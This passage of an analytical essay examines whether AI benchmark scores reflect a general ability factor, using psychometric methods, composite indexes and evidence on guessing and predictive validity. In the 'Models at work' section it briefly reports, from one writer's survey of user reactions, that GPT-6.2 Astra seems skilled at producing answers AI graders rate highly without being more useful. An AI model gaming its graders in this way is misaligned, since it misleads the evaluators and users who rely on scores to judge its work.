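The claim of a decline rests on separate analyses of each period. Leaving out GPQA-Diamond made a few more models available:

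| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The 64 percent in the last row comes from four models. Once each test's average is subtracted, four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so at most three components can have any variance, and the first must have at least a third of it. With a sample this small, four unrelated tests would give a first component with about 60 percent of the variance on average. The 64 percent is therefore consistent with either a weakened general factor or none, and it is little evidence of a decline. Krakauer acknowledges that nobody can test this result statistically.

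For the same four models, Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 as a sign that a second dimension is emerging. That number is too high, because the eigenvalues of four tests must add up to 4 and the first accounts for 64 percent of that, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44. The error apparently comes from dividing by three instead of four when calculating the variance. The corrected value is 1.41, which is still above the usual threshold of 1, but that threshold is no more trustworthy here than it was for the eight skills.

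The earlier drop, from 92 to 80 percent, is based on more data. With GPQA-Diamond included, the drop is from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer thinks the drop reflects real divergence between models, because a period of a few months leaves little room for a general upward trend.

Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, though. For a single pair of tests, the difference between a correlation of 0.90 among eight models and one of 0.73 among seven is well within sampling error. Averaging over several pairs helps only a little, because all the pairs use scores from the same few models.

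A narrower range of ability would also lower the percentage, even if the relationship between abilities stayed the same. Suppose four tests all correlate at 0.90, so that general ability accounts for 0.90 of each test's variance and everything else for 0.10. If the next group of models is only half as spread out in general ability, that part of the variance shrinks to a quarter of its former size, or 0.225, and the rest stays at 0.10. The correlation is now 0.225/0.325 = 0.69, and the first component's share falls from about 92 to 77 percent. This is close to the decline Krakauer found. Some narrowing is likely, because leading models had become more alike on older benchmarks, where many were approaching the maximum score.

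When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, the first component always explained more than 90 percent of the variance on the four benchmarks. Its share peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 percent. This is weak evidence against a decline, because the large differences between early and late models dominate the pooled data, as in the example of two generations.

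Krakauer also found that after removing the general factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between what remained of the scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But removing a component to which all five tests contribute almost equally leaves remainders that add up to about zero for each model, so if one is high, the others must be low on average. With five tests of equal variance, this forces the average correlation to be −1/4, almost exactly the observed figure, whether or not there are trade-offs.

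MATH and GPQA-Diamond still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53. Hard mathematics and science may therefore form one group of abilities below the general factor, and simpler arithmetic and programming another.

The evidence doesn't yet show that the general factor is weakening. Haznitrama and colleagues found a share of 75 percent in a much larger sample in 2026, about the same as the formula gives for the models Ilić and Gignac studied in 2024. The two studies used different tests and models, so they don't show that the factor has stayed constant either. A proper test would compare large groups of independent models from different years, with a similar spread of ability in each group, on benchmarks that none of the models had nearly solved.

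## What produces the general factor in AI models

A general factor summarises the correlations between AI models' test scores without explaining them. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that makes a test taker do well or badly on every test.

Psychologists express the distinction with two kinds of statistical model. In a reflective model, g is a cause, and the score on each test j is partly its effect:

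X_j = λ_j × g + ε_j

Here λ_j is the test's loading and ε_j is everything specific to that test. In a formative model, g is an index that researchers calculate from the scores:

g = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_kX_k

Socioeconomic status can be an index of this kind, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Van Heerden explain in *The theoretical status of latent variables* (2003). A weighted sum of income and education may predict health well even if no hidden quantity makes people both rich and educated.

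A reflective model that fits the data well doesn't show that an underlying attribute causes the correlations between scores, but psychologists routinely draw that conclusion, according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. Borsboom and colleagues show that two models, one with a single hidden variable and one with two correlated ones, imply exactly the same correlations, so any data fit both equally well.

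### Four explanations of the general factor in people

The oldest explanation is that people differ in one underlying capacity that they use on every test. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain. If two tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 on this capacity, their scores correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Godfrey Thomson's explanation needs no such capacity. Suppose the mind has thousands of small, independent processes, each test uses a random sample of them, and a person's score is the sum of how well the sampled processes work. If one test uses a proportion p₁ of the processes and another uses p₂, the expected correlation is

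r = √p₁ × √p₂

A test that uses 64 percent of the processes and one that uses 36 percent then correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the same as before. The square roots of these shares behave exactly like loadings on a general factor, although hardly any process is used by every test. If 12 tests each used 45 percent of the processes, only about 7 processes in 100,000 would contribute to all 12.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism in 2006. In their theory, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow during development, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from a mathematics lesson. A simplified version with two abilities is

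x₁ = a₁ + c × x₂
x₂ = a₂ + c × x₁

where a₁ and a₂ are the levels a child would reach without any help from the other ability, and c is the strength of that help. If a₁ and a₂ are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2c/(1 + c²). With c = 0.25, the correlation is 0.47. Sarraf and colleagues describe g in this theory as an index with no causal role.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 process overlap theory resembles Thomson's but gives some processes a much larger role. Most tests require a few executive processes, such as controlling attention, along with skills specific to words or shapes. Weak attention can lead to a poor score even when the specific skills are excellent. Tests of fluid reasoning depend most on the executive processes, which would explain why fluid reasoning is so closely related to the general factor.

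A table of scores can't tell these theories apart, but they make different predictions about training.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | What training one skill does to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One capacity | Every test uses it | Nothing, unless the training raises the capacity |
| Overlapping samples | Tests share many small processes | Helps if it strengthens shared processes |
| Mutualism | Abilities help one another grow | Helps, perhaps slowly |
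| Process overlap | Most tests need the same executive processes | Little, unless those processes improve |

In the mutualism example, raising a₁ by 1 point eventually raises the other ability by c/(1 − c²), or 0.27 points. The weak far transfer in adults who trained their working memory is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this theory, but less so if the abilities mainly strengthen one another in childhood.

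### Differences between test takers and changes within one

A strong correlation across test takers doesn't mean that training one skill improves another. Suppose four developers with different budgets each spend the same amount on mathematics as on programming, and training in one subject does nothing for the other. Their models might get these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
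| A | 30 | 35 |
| B | 50 | 45 |
| C | 60 | 65 |
| D | 80 | 75 |

The two sets of scores correlate at 0.96, and a regression line through them predicts that a model with 70 in mathematics will have about 68 in programming. Suppose B's developer then trains it on more mathematics, which raises its mathematics score from 50 to 70 but leaves its programming score at 45. The correlation across the four models falls to 0.76, which would still suggest a strong general factor.

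A negative correlation between two skills also doesn't show that training one fails to improve the other. Suppose every developer has 100 units of training to divide between mathematics and programming, and each unit adds 1 point to its own subject and 0.3 points to the other. A developer who uses m units on mathematics gets a model that scores 30 + 0.7m in mathematics and 100 − 0.7m in programming. If developers choose different values of m, the correlation between the two scores across models is −1, even though every unit of training improves both skills.

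Borsboom and colleagues argue that, for human tests, a standard measurement model can support the claim that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, but not the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused Einstein's answers. The model treats each person's position on the factor as a constant, and a constant can't vary with anything. They consider the statement that Einstein would have scored lower with John's intelligence to be really a comparison between the two men.

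*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that the two structures differ in people. In the study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks of speed and memory on about 100 days over six months. The researchers compared the usual correlations across people with correlations across days for each person. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern differed from person to person. One likely reason is that genes and schooling vary a lot between people but hardly change from day to day, while motivation varies in both ways.

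A test taker's position on the factor can also change when the test taker hasn't changed. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) gives the example of John, who is one standard deviation above the average on g, higher than 84 percent of the population. If the average rises by one standard deviation, John's score drops to 0, although John hasn't changed. This happens to AI models all the time. GPT-4's position falls whenever better models join the comparison, even if its weights stay the same.

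Borsboom finds it unsatisfying to treat g as only differences between people, because research on the genes or brain processes behind intelligence would then make little sense. AI researchers can more easily study changes within an individual, since they can retrain a model and test it again. In experiments, retraining models on mathematics problems improved some of their other abilities and damaged others, which correlations across finished models would not have predicted.

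### What differs between AI models

A cause of the general factor has to vary between models, because something they all have to the same degree can't explain why some do better than others. Krakauer suggests that models' scores may correlate because the models share the transformer architecture and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A shared architecture can't be the cause by itself, but it helps explain why other differences between models have such broad effects. A language model uses largely the same weights for poetry and algebra, so a larger or better-trained network can improve at both.

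To test whether a common mechanism produces the general factor, Krakauer removed the factor from the correlations among four benchmarks in two periods and compared what remained. Four of the six remaining correlations had the same sign in both periods, and all four were negative. This is weak evidence of a stable mechanism, because removing a general factor tends to make the remaining correlations negative in any period, as it did with Krakauer's five benchmarks.

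Size is the best-documented difference between models. In Kearns's data, a model's parameter count (its number of weights) accounts for 47.4 percent of the variance in scores on the dominant factor. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor has a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size, which corresponds to 49 percent of the variance. Kearns gives a lower figure of 25 percent for Ilić and Gignac's 591 models.

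The computation used in pretraining grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so two models with the same number of parameters can differ tenfold in computation. Differences in computation may therefore explain some of the variance that parameter count does not.

Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. The data covered 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026. Release date accounted for 50.5 percent of the variance in the first factor. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a closer link across 757 models, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date.

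Release date is a proxy for more computation, better data and better training methods. When Zhu subtracted the score expected for each release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This drop of 14.9 points has a 95 percent interval of −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be due to chance. The adjusted scores still had one factor strong enough to keep under Zhu's rule. In Krakauer's smaller sample, all ten correlations between five benchmarks stayed positive after a similar adjustment, averaging 0.71.

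Zhu then added computing power to the adjustment for the 58 models with published figures. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both lowered it by 9.3. The smaller drop doesn't mean that computing power is unimportant, because the share compares the first factor with two smaller ones and can rise when an adjustment takes proportionally more from the smaller factors. Later models also tend to be larger, so the effects of date and computing power are hard to separate.

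Developers may also produce the correlations by working on many benchmarks at once, as in the invented example. Krakauer points out that laboratories train their models with known benchmarks in mind, a feedback loop that human testing mostly lacks. But when Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same preparation, the models' rankings became more consistent across benchmarks, so unequal practice for particular tests can't be the main source of that consistency. Their method doesn't rule out broader differences in training, such as one developer having better data for every subject.

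Better models aren't better at everything. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Correlations were mostly strong and positive within clusters of similar benchmarks, but weak or negative between capability and safety. If money and skilled staff raised every score a developer cared about, we would expect safety scores to rise too. The weak and negative correlations are only a limited objection to a general factor of ability, because many safety benchmarks test how a model behaves, such as whether its answers are biased, more than what it can do.

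Some of the human theories have plausible counterparts in AI. Pretraining could work like mutualism if learning to read English well helps a model learn from mathematics textbooks. The transfer experiments provide little evidence about this, since nearly all of them began after pretraining. Answering in the required form could work like an executive process, because a model that can't do it fails every test, whatever its other abilities. In Kearns's data, the scoring software counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so no model could fail by giving an unusable answer. Weak models might still have had trouble matching letters to options, which would have lowered their scores on all 19 tasks.

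We can't tell from leaderboards which of these causes matters most, because size, data, methods and date all change together. Researchers could train a few hundred small models, choosing the size, amount of text and mixture of subjects at random for each. If the correlations between tasks nearly disappeared among models with the same size and amount of text, scale would explain most of the general factor.

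### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis wrongly treats model size as a capability, because it has no data on size and finds whatever explains most of the variance. Kearns instead proposes the structured capabilities model, which includes size explicitly and has three parts.

It first rescales each task score. If B is the proportion of correct answers and c is the proportion expected from guessing, the rescaled score is, apart from two constants,

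B′ = log((B − c) / (1 − B))

On a task with two options, c is 0.5. A score of 75 percent becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0, and 90 percent becomes log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39.

The model then assumes that each of five capabilities depends partly on size:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Because of the logarithm, doubling from 7 to 14 billion parameters adds as much as doubling from 70 to 140 billion. The remainder accounts for differences in capability between models of the same size.

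Finally, each rescaled task score is a sum of the five capabilities, weighted by their loadings, plus an error specific to that task. Parameter count affects scores only through the capabilities. The errors allow for quirks such as confusing instructions.

To see whether these capabilities generalise, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to learn how the capabilities related to the missing task, and predicted the top 20 percent's scores on it. Kearns compared these predictions with those of two simpler methods.

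| Method | Mean squared error on the top 20 percent |
| --- | --- |
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Five principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

The difference between 1.156 and 1.473 was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70 percent of it comes from a single task, which involves using a description of someone's day to work out when they could have done something. The significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both come from the same 19 tasks. Comparing the methods task by task is more sensitive, but the result is still not significant. The structured model had the lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, and if the methods were equally good, a given one would do at least that well about 18 percent of the time (p ≈ 0.18). Kearns's method may be better, but this experiment doesn't show it.

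### Whether the general factor is illusory

Kearns concludes that including model size shows the dominant factor to be "illusory", and that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale.

The main evidence is that the dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance, splits in the structured model into factors with 41, 36 and 14 percent, plus two very small ones. But rescaling the scores had already split it into shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent without any information about size, so adding size made almost no difference.

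The new capabilities are also closely related to size. Parameter count accounts for 38, 55 and 42 percent of the variance in the three largest capabilities, compared with 47 percent for the original factor. If 47 percent makes the original factor a mere proxy for size, the capability at 55 percent should be one too, yet Kearns treats it as real.

Including size did improve the Akaike information criterion, which fell from 222,038 to 218,743. Lower is better on this measure, which favours statistical models that make the data more probable with fewer parameters. The comparative fit index, which doesn't take size into account in the same way, got slightly worse, falling from 0.984 to 0.978. The improvement in the Akaike criterion shows that size helps to predict capabilities, which hardly anyone disputes, but something general could still remain once size is known.

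Size leaves about 53 percent of the variance in the dominant factor unexplained. When Kearns subtracted the score expected for each model's size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the average correlation between ability tests in people. By the formula used earlier, the first component still explains at least 51 percent of the variance. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.561, more than twice that of either method based on scores, so a model's results on other tasks contain a great deal of information that its size doesn't.

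Even if model size explained all of the general factor, the ability would still be real. Among children aged 5 to 12, age accounts for much of the variance in both vocabulary and arithmetic, but older children really do know more words. Likewise, when a large model solves more problems than a small one, it really is more able, partly because of its size.

The example of age also supports part of Kearns's warning. In the same group of children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, not because they depend on a common ability. A general factor that comes largely from scale could likewise combine many separate skills that improve together because developers make the whole network larger and train it on more data of every kind. Kearns acknowledges that the structured model is observational and can't establish causes.

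## Whether a single general score predicts performance in use

Employers and schools use ability tests because the scores predict outcomes they care about, whatever causes the general factor. Psychologists call this predictive validity, the degree to which test scores correlate with an outcome outside the test, such as a supervisor's rating of someone's work. The questionnaires on sexism and racism lacked predictive validity for AI models, but IQ tests do have it for people, though less than psychologists once thought.

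For many years the standard figure for the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett and colleagues (2022) reanalysed earlier meta-analyses and lowered it to 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used data from this century and found 0.22. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve and their correlation is r, the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers is also the better performer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 67 percent for a correlation of 0.51, 60 percent for 0.31 and 57 percent for 0.22.

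The revision is about a statistical correction. Employers can compare scores with performance only for people they hired. If they hired mostly high scorers, this group varies less than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards:

corrected r = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the people hired, and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired. With r = 0.25 and u = 1.5, the corrected value is 0.36. But if the employer hardly used the test in hiring, u should be close to 1 and the correlation should stay near 0.25. Sackett's *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains that earlier meta-analyses had applied such corrections in a flawed way. Some psychologists think the new figure is too low, because it depends on subjective decisions about when to correct.

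### How researchers build a single score for AI models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats each benchmark like a single exam question and adds a slope to the Rasch model:

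expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50 percent. A statistical program estimates all three quantities together from a table of results, so two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they took.

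WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores look like IQs but aren't defined relative to a norm group. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the size of an ECI point, like the size of an IQ point, depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. A rise from 130 to 140 is therefore not necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 150.

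Artificial Analysis chooses the weights itself. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these for the current version of its Intelligence Index:

| Category | What the model does | Weight (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge work | Tasks from multi-week business projects | 15 |
| Knowledge work | Workflows across several business apps | 5 |
| Knowledge work | Questions about long professional documents | 5 |
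| Coding | Changes to open-source software | 15 |
| Coding | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10 |
| Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 15 |
| Science | Research-level physics problems | 10 |
| General | Factual questions: correct answers | 10 |
| General | Factual questions: not guessing | 5 |
| General | Hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10 |

In the previous section's terms, the ECI uses a reflective model, in which capability produces the scores, and the Intelligence Index is formative. A formative index can be useful without a general factor, but changing its weights can change how it ranks models.

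### What remains once general capability is removed

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns in benchmark scores beyond general capability. The first principal component accounted for about half the variance, and the weights listed for it were all positive. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and badly at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

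Many of the possible scores were missing, so the analysis filled them in from similar models' results. This can make scores look more correlated than they are.

Epoch AI calls the world "deep" if a single ability produces the large first component, and "contingent" if developers produce it by working on many separate abilities at once. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

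If models' scores correlate across tasks only because most developers train for the same tasks, a general score would still predict performance on those tasks. But it would be of little use for predicting performance on an unusual task that no developer had worked on, which is where a buyer most needs a prediction.

### Evidence that general scores predict other results

Scores on one benchmark predict scores on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The ECI also correlates well with the individual benchmarks, but this is weak evidence because the ECI is calculated from them.

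*Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, was an early attempt to predict how stronger models would perform from the results of weaker ones. It reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few components. Results on simple benchmarks predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent well. Kearns later also predicted performance on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately from models' other scores than from their size.

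*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, compared its combined capability scores with task lengths from the organisation METR, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a given reliability. According to chrisg777's notes on the paper, the combined score fitted task lengths better than most single benchmarks did. The median single benchmark accounted for 62 percent of the variance. A few benchmarks did better than the combined score, but for each of these, at most 13 models also had results on METR's tasks.

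Mixing old and new models inflates these relationships, as it does the general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives METR's task lengths as an example. A buyer usually chooses among current models, whose scores are much closer together. The range correction used for hiring can be reversed to estimate the correlation within this narrower group. Suppose that an index correlates at 0.9 with usefulness for some job across all models of the past few years, and that the current leaders have only a quarter of that spread (u = 0.25). The formula then gives a correlation of 0.46 among the leaders. If two leaders were picked at random, the higher-scoring one would be more useful 65 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for two models from the full group.

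All of these outcomes also come from tests, so a correlation between the ECI and METR's task lengths resembles a correlation of IQ with exam results more than one with job performance.

### Guessing

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same index score, 53, but the two models behave very differently when they don't know an answer. AA-Omniscience tests models on 3,000 factual questions and lets them decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports a rate of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

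GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, is second on the index, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Its guessing rate at maximum effort is 59 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Guessing this often hardly lowers its score, since cutting the rate to 4 percent, with everything else unchanged, would add 0.05 × 55 = 2.75 points.

A guessing rate of 50 percent means that a model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each model's October results can be estimated from the published figures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a guessing rate of 50 percent, so its share of right answers a satisfies a − 0.5(1 − a) = 0.48, which makes a about 65 percent.

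| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Share of its answers that are wrong (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21 |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly of these three models, but about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong, partly because it declines to answer half the questions. These questions are hard, so error rates should be much lower in ordinary use.

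### Consistency on simple questions

Most benchmarks score a model by its average success, which doesn't show how its failures are distributed. Suppose two models each solve 97 of 100 tasks on average. One always fails the same three, while the other has a 3 percent chance of failing each task on every attempt. After four attempts at every task, the first model will have solved 97 tasks every time and the second about 89 (100 × 0.97⁴). Users can learn to avoid the three tasks the first model fails, but they can't avoid the second model's errors this way because those can occur on any task.

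Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability with 544 prompts, in families of four closely related versions. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The best five of the 18 models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every task family, but on average they succeeded consistently in only 85.8 percent of families. Among the 12 models the paper compares in more detail, each succeeded at least once in 98.5 to 100 percent of families, but the share in which they succeeded consistently ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. Measuring only whether a model could ever do these tasks would have shown almost no difference between the best and worst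 models.

These percentages don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts and failing it would look absurd. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model. Its high rank on the Intelligence Index therefore predicted its consistency on simple questions well, but poorly predicted how it handles questions it can't answer.

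### Models at work

Models that do better on the Intelligence Index sometimes do no better, or do worse, on more specific tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher on the index than GPT-6 Astra but no higher on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the general index but lost 3 on the coding one, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers to questions about software. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall but trailed at least three other models on business projects. The best of the three, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was ahead by 69 Elo points, a lead that normally means winning about 60 percent of comparisons.

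Users complain about problems these tests may not measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra. The model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and it seems very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly. AI judges help grade tests that make up at least 35 percent of the Intelligence Index, so this skill could raise a model's score without making it more useful. However, this is one writer's collection of opinions, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to post.

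Field experiments give firmer evidence about AI at work, but the best-known ones used models that are now long out of date. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less experienced agents gained much more, while the most experienced gained very little. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

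The effects in these experiments depended on the worker and the job as well as the model, which a score for the model alone can't reflect. Neither experiment tested whether an index predicts performance, because neither compared many models with different scores. To measure predictive validity as psychologists do, researchers would have to assign a dozen or more current models at random to the same kind of work and correlate their index scores with the results.

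Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in a field's real tasks. In the finance index, multi-step knowledge work gets 30 percent of the weight and business knowledge gets 25 percent. This is a sensible way to choose test content, but common tasks aren't always the ones that separate good work from bad, so these weights may not be the best for predicting performance in use.

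### Rating tasks and models on several scales

A general score can't show which questions a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which averages 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition. That average doesn't show how the model's chances differ between the easiest problem and the hardest. Item response theory can estimate its chances on each problem, but only after enough models have tried that problem.

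They instead use a language model to rate the demands of each question in advance, following written rubrics for 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is, which helps to detect memorisation, and how much material it contains. The amount of material matters because a model that gets each easy sum right 98 percent of the time will get ten in one question all right only 82 percent of the time, even though ten sums demand no more mathematical ability than one.

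Zhou and colleagues plot each model's success against the demand on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has about an even chance of success. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). It will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would predict success, since the model's abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25.

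The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. They trained a program to predict from the demand levels whether a model would answer a question correctly. The program did better than predictors that used the text of the question, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Microsoft, where some of the researchers work, put its accuracy at about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. How good that accuracy is depends on how often the models succeed. If a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80 percent of the time.

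This comparison didn't include a general score such as the ECI as a predictor, so it is unclear how much the 18 abilities would add to such a score. They probably add most for models with uneven profiles. The method could also reduce guessing, because users could withhold questions that a model is likely to get wrong or send them to a different model.

A smaller change is to keep item response theory and add a few dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* first places people and models on the same scale. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty rating fits both. The extended version of the index gives each test taker four abilities instead of one.

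### When one number is enough

A general score is good enough for tracking progress over several years, when most abilities have risen together and old benchmarks have become too easy. It also works for drawing up a shortlist. In September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the Intelligence Index, and few users with demanding tasks would have needed further tests to choose between them.

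Small differences in index score are a poor basis for choosing between leading models. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. One point is equivalent to a change of 20 percentage points in the guessing rate, or 10 percentage points in the share of factual questions answered correctly.

The cost of errors can easily matter more. Suppose that a right answer to a factual question is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and declining to answer is worth nothing. On the October figures, the expected value per question is

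Claude Opus 5.5: 0.65 − 0.17c
Gemini 4 Carbon: 0.58 − 0.05c
Gemini 4 Argon: 0.48 − 0.02c

Without this rounding, Claude Opus 5.5 is the best choice if c is below about 0.6, Gemini 4 Carbon if c is between 0.6 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon if c is above about 4, which means a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. At the time, Gemini 4 Argon was 9 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon on the general index.

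For a particular job, a trial on the buyer's own tasks is better evidence than any index, but a small trial is imprecise. If a model succeeds on 80 percent of such tasks, a trial of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A trial of that size can distinguish the model from one that succeeds on 60 percent, but not from one that succeeds on 82 percent. When models are that close, price may be a better basis for choosing between them. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol scores about the same on the Intelligence Index as GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 15 percent of the cost per task.

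## How human terms mislead about what AI models can do

Most people who read about an AI model's score never test the model themselves, and instead go by what the same score would mean for a person. Someone with an IQ of 136 probably did well at school, and someone who has passed the bar exam has studied law for years. Such inferences fail for AI models in several recurring ways, some of which make a model look less capable than it is.

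### From a rank to a person

In July 2026, 凤凰网 reported GPT-5.6's offline score of 136 under a headline that called the model smarter than 99 percent of humans. CryptoSlate had earlier described GPT-5.4 Pro's public score of 150 as higher than those of 99.96 percent of humans, and presented it as a signal to financial markets.

Both percentages are correct as ranks on the human scale. But it is a mistake to infer "is smarter" from "scored higher on these puzzles", an inference that is risky even when comparing people. The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry argues in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever* that calling someone intelligent suggests they are also sensible, inventive and prudent. IQ predicts success at school and work fairly well, but Curry describes it as a weak predictor of creativity and judgment and no predictor of prudence.

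If two abilities correlate at 0.5, a person at the 99th percentile on one (2.4 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 136) will on average be 1.2 standard deviations above average on the other, which is about the 88th percentile. Nobody knows what correlation to use for a model, because the human figure comes from differences between people.

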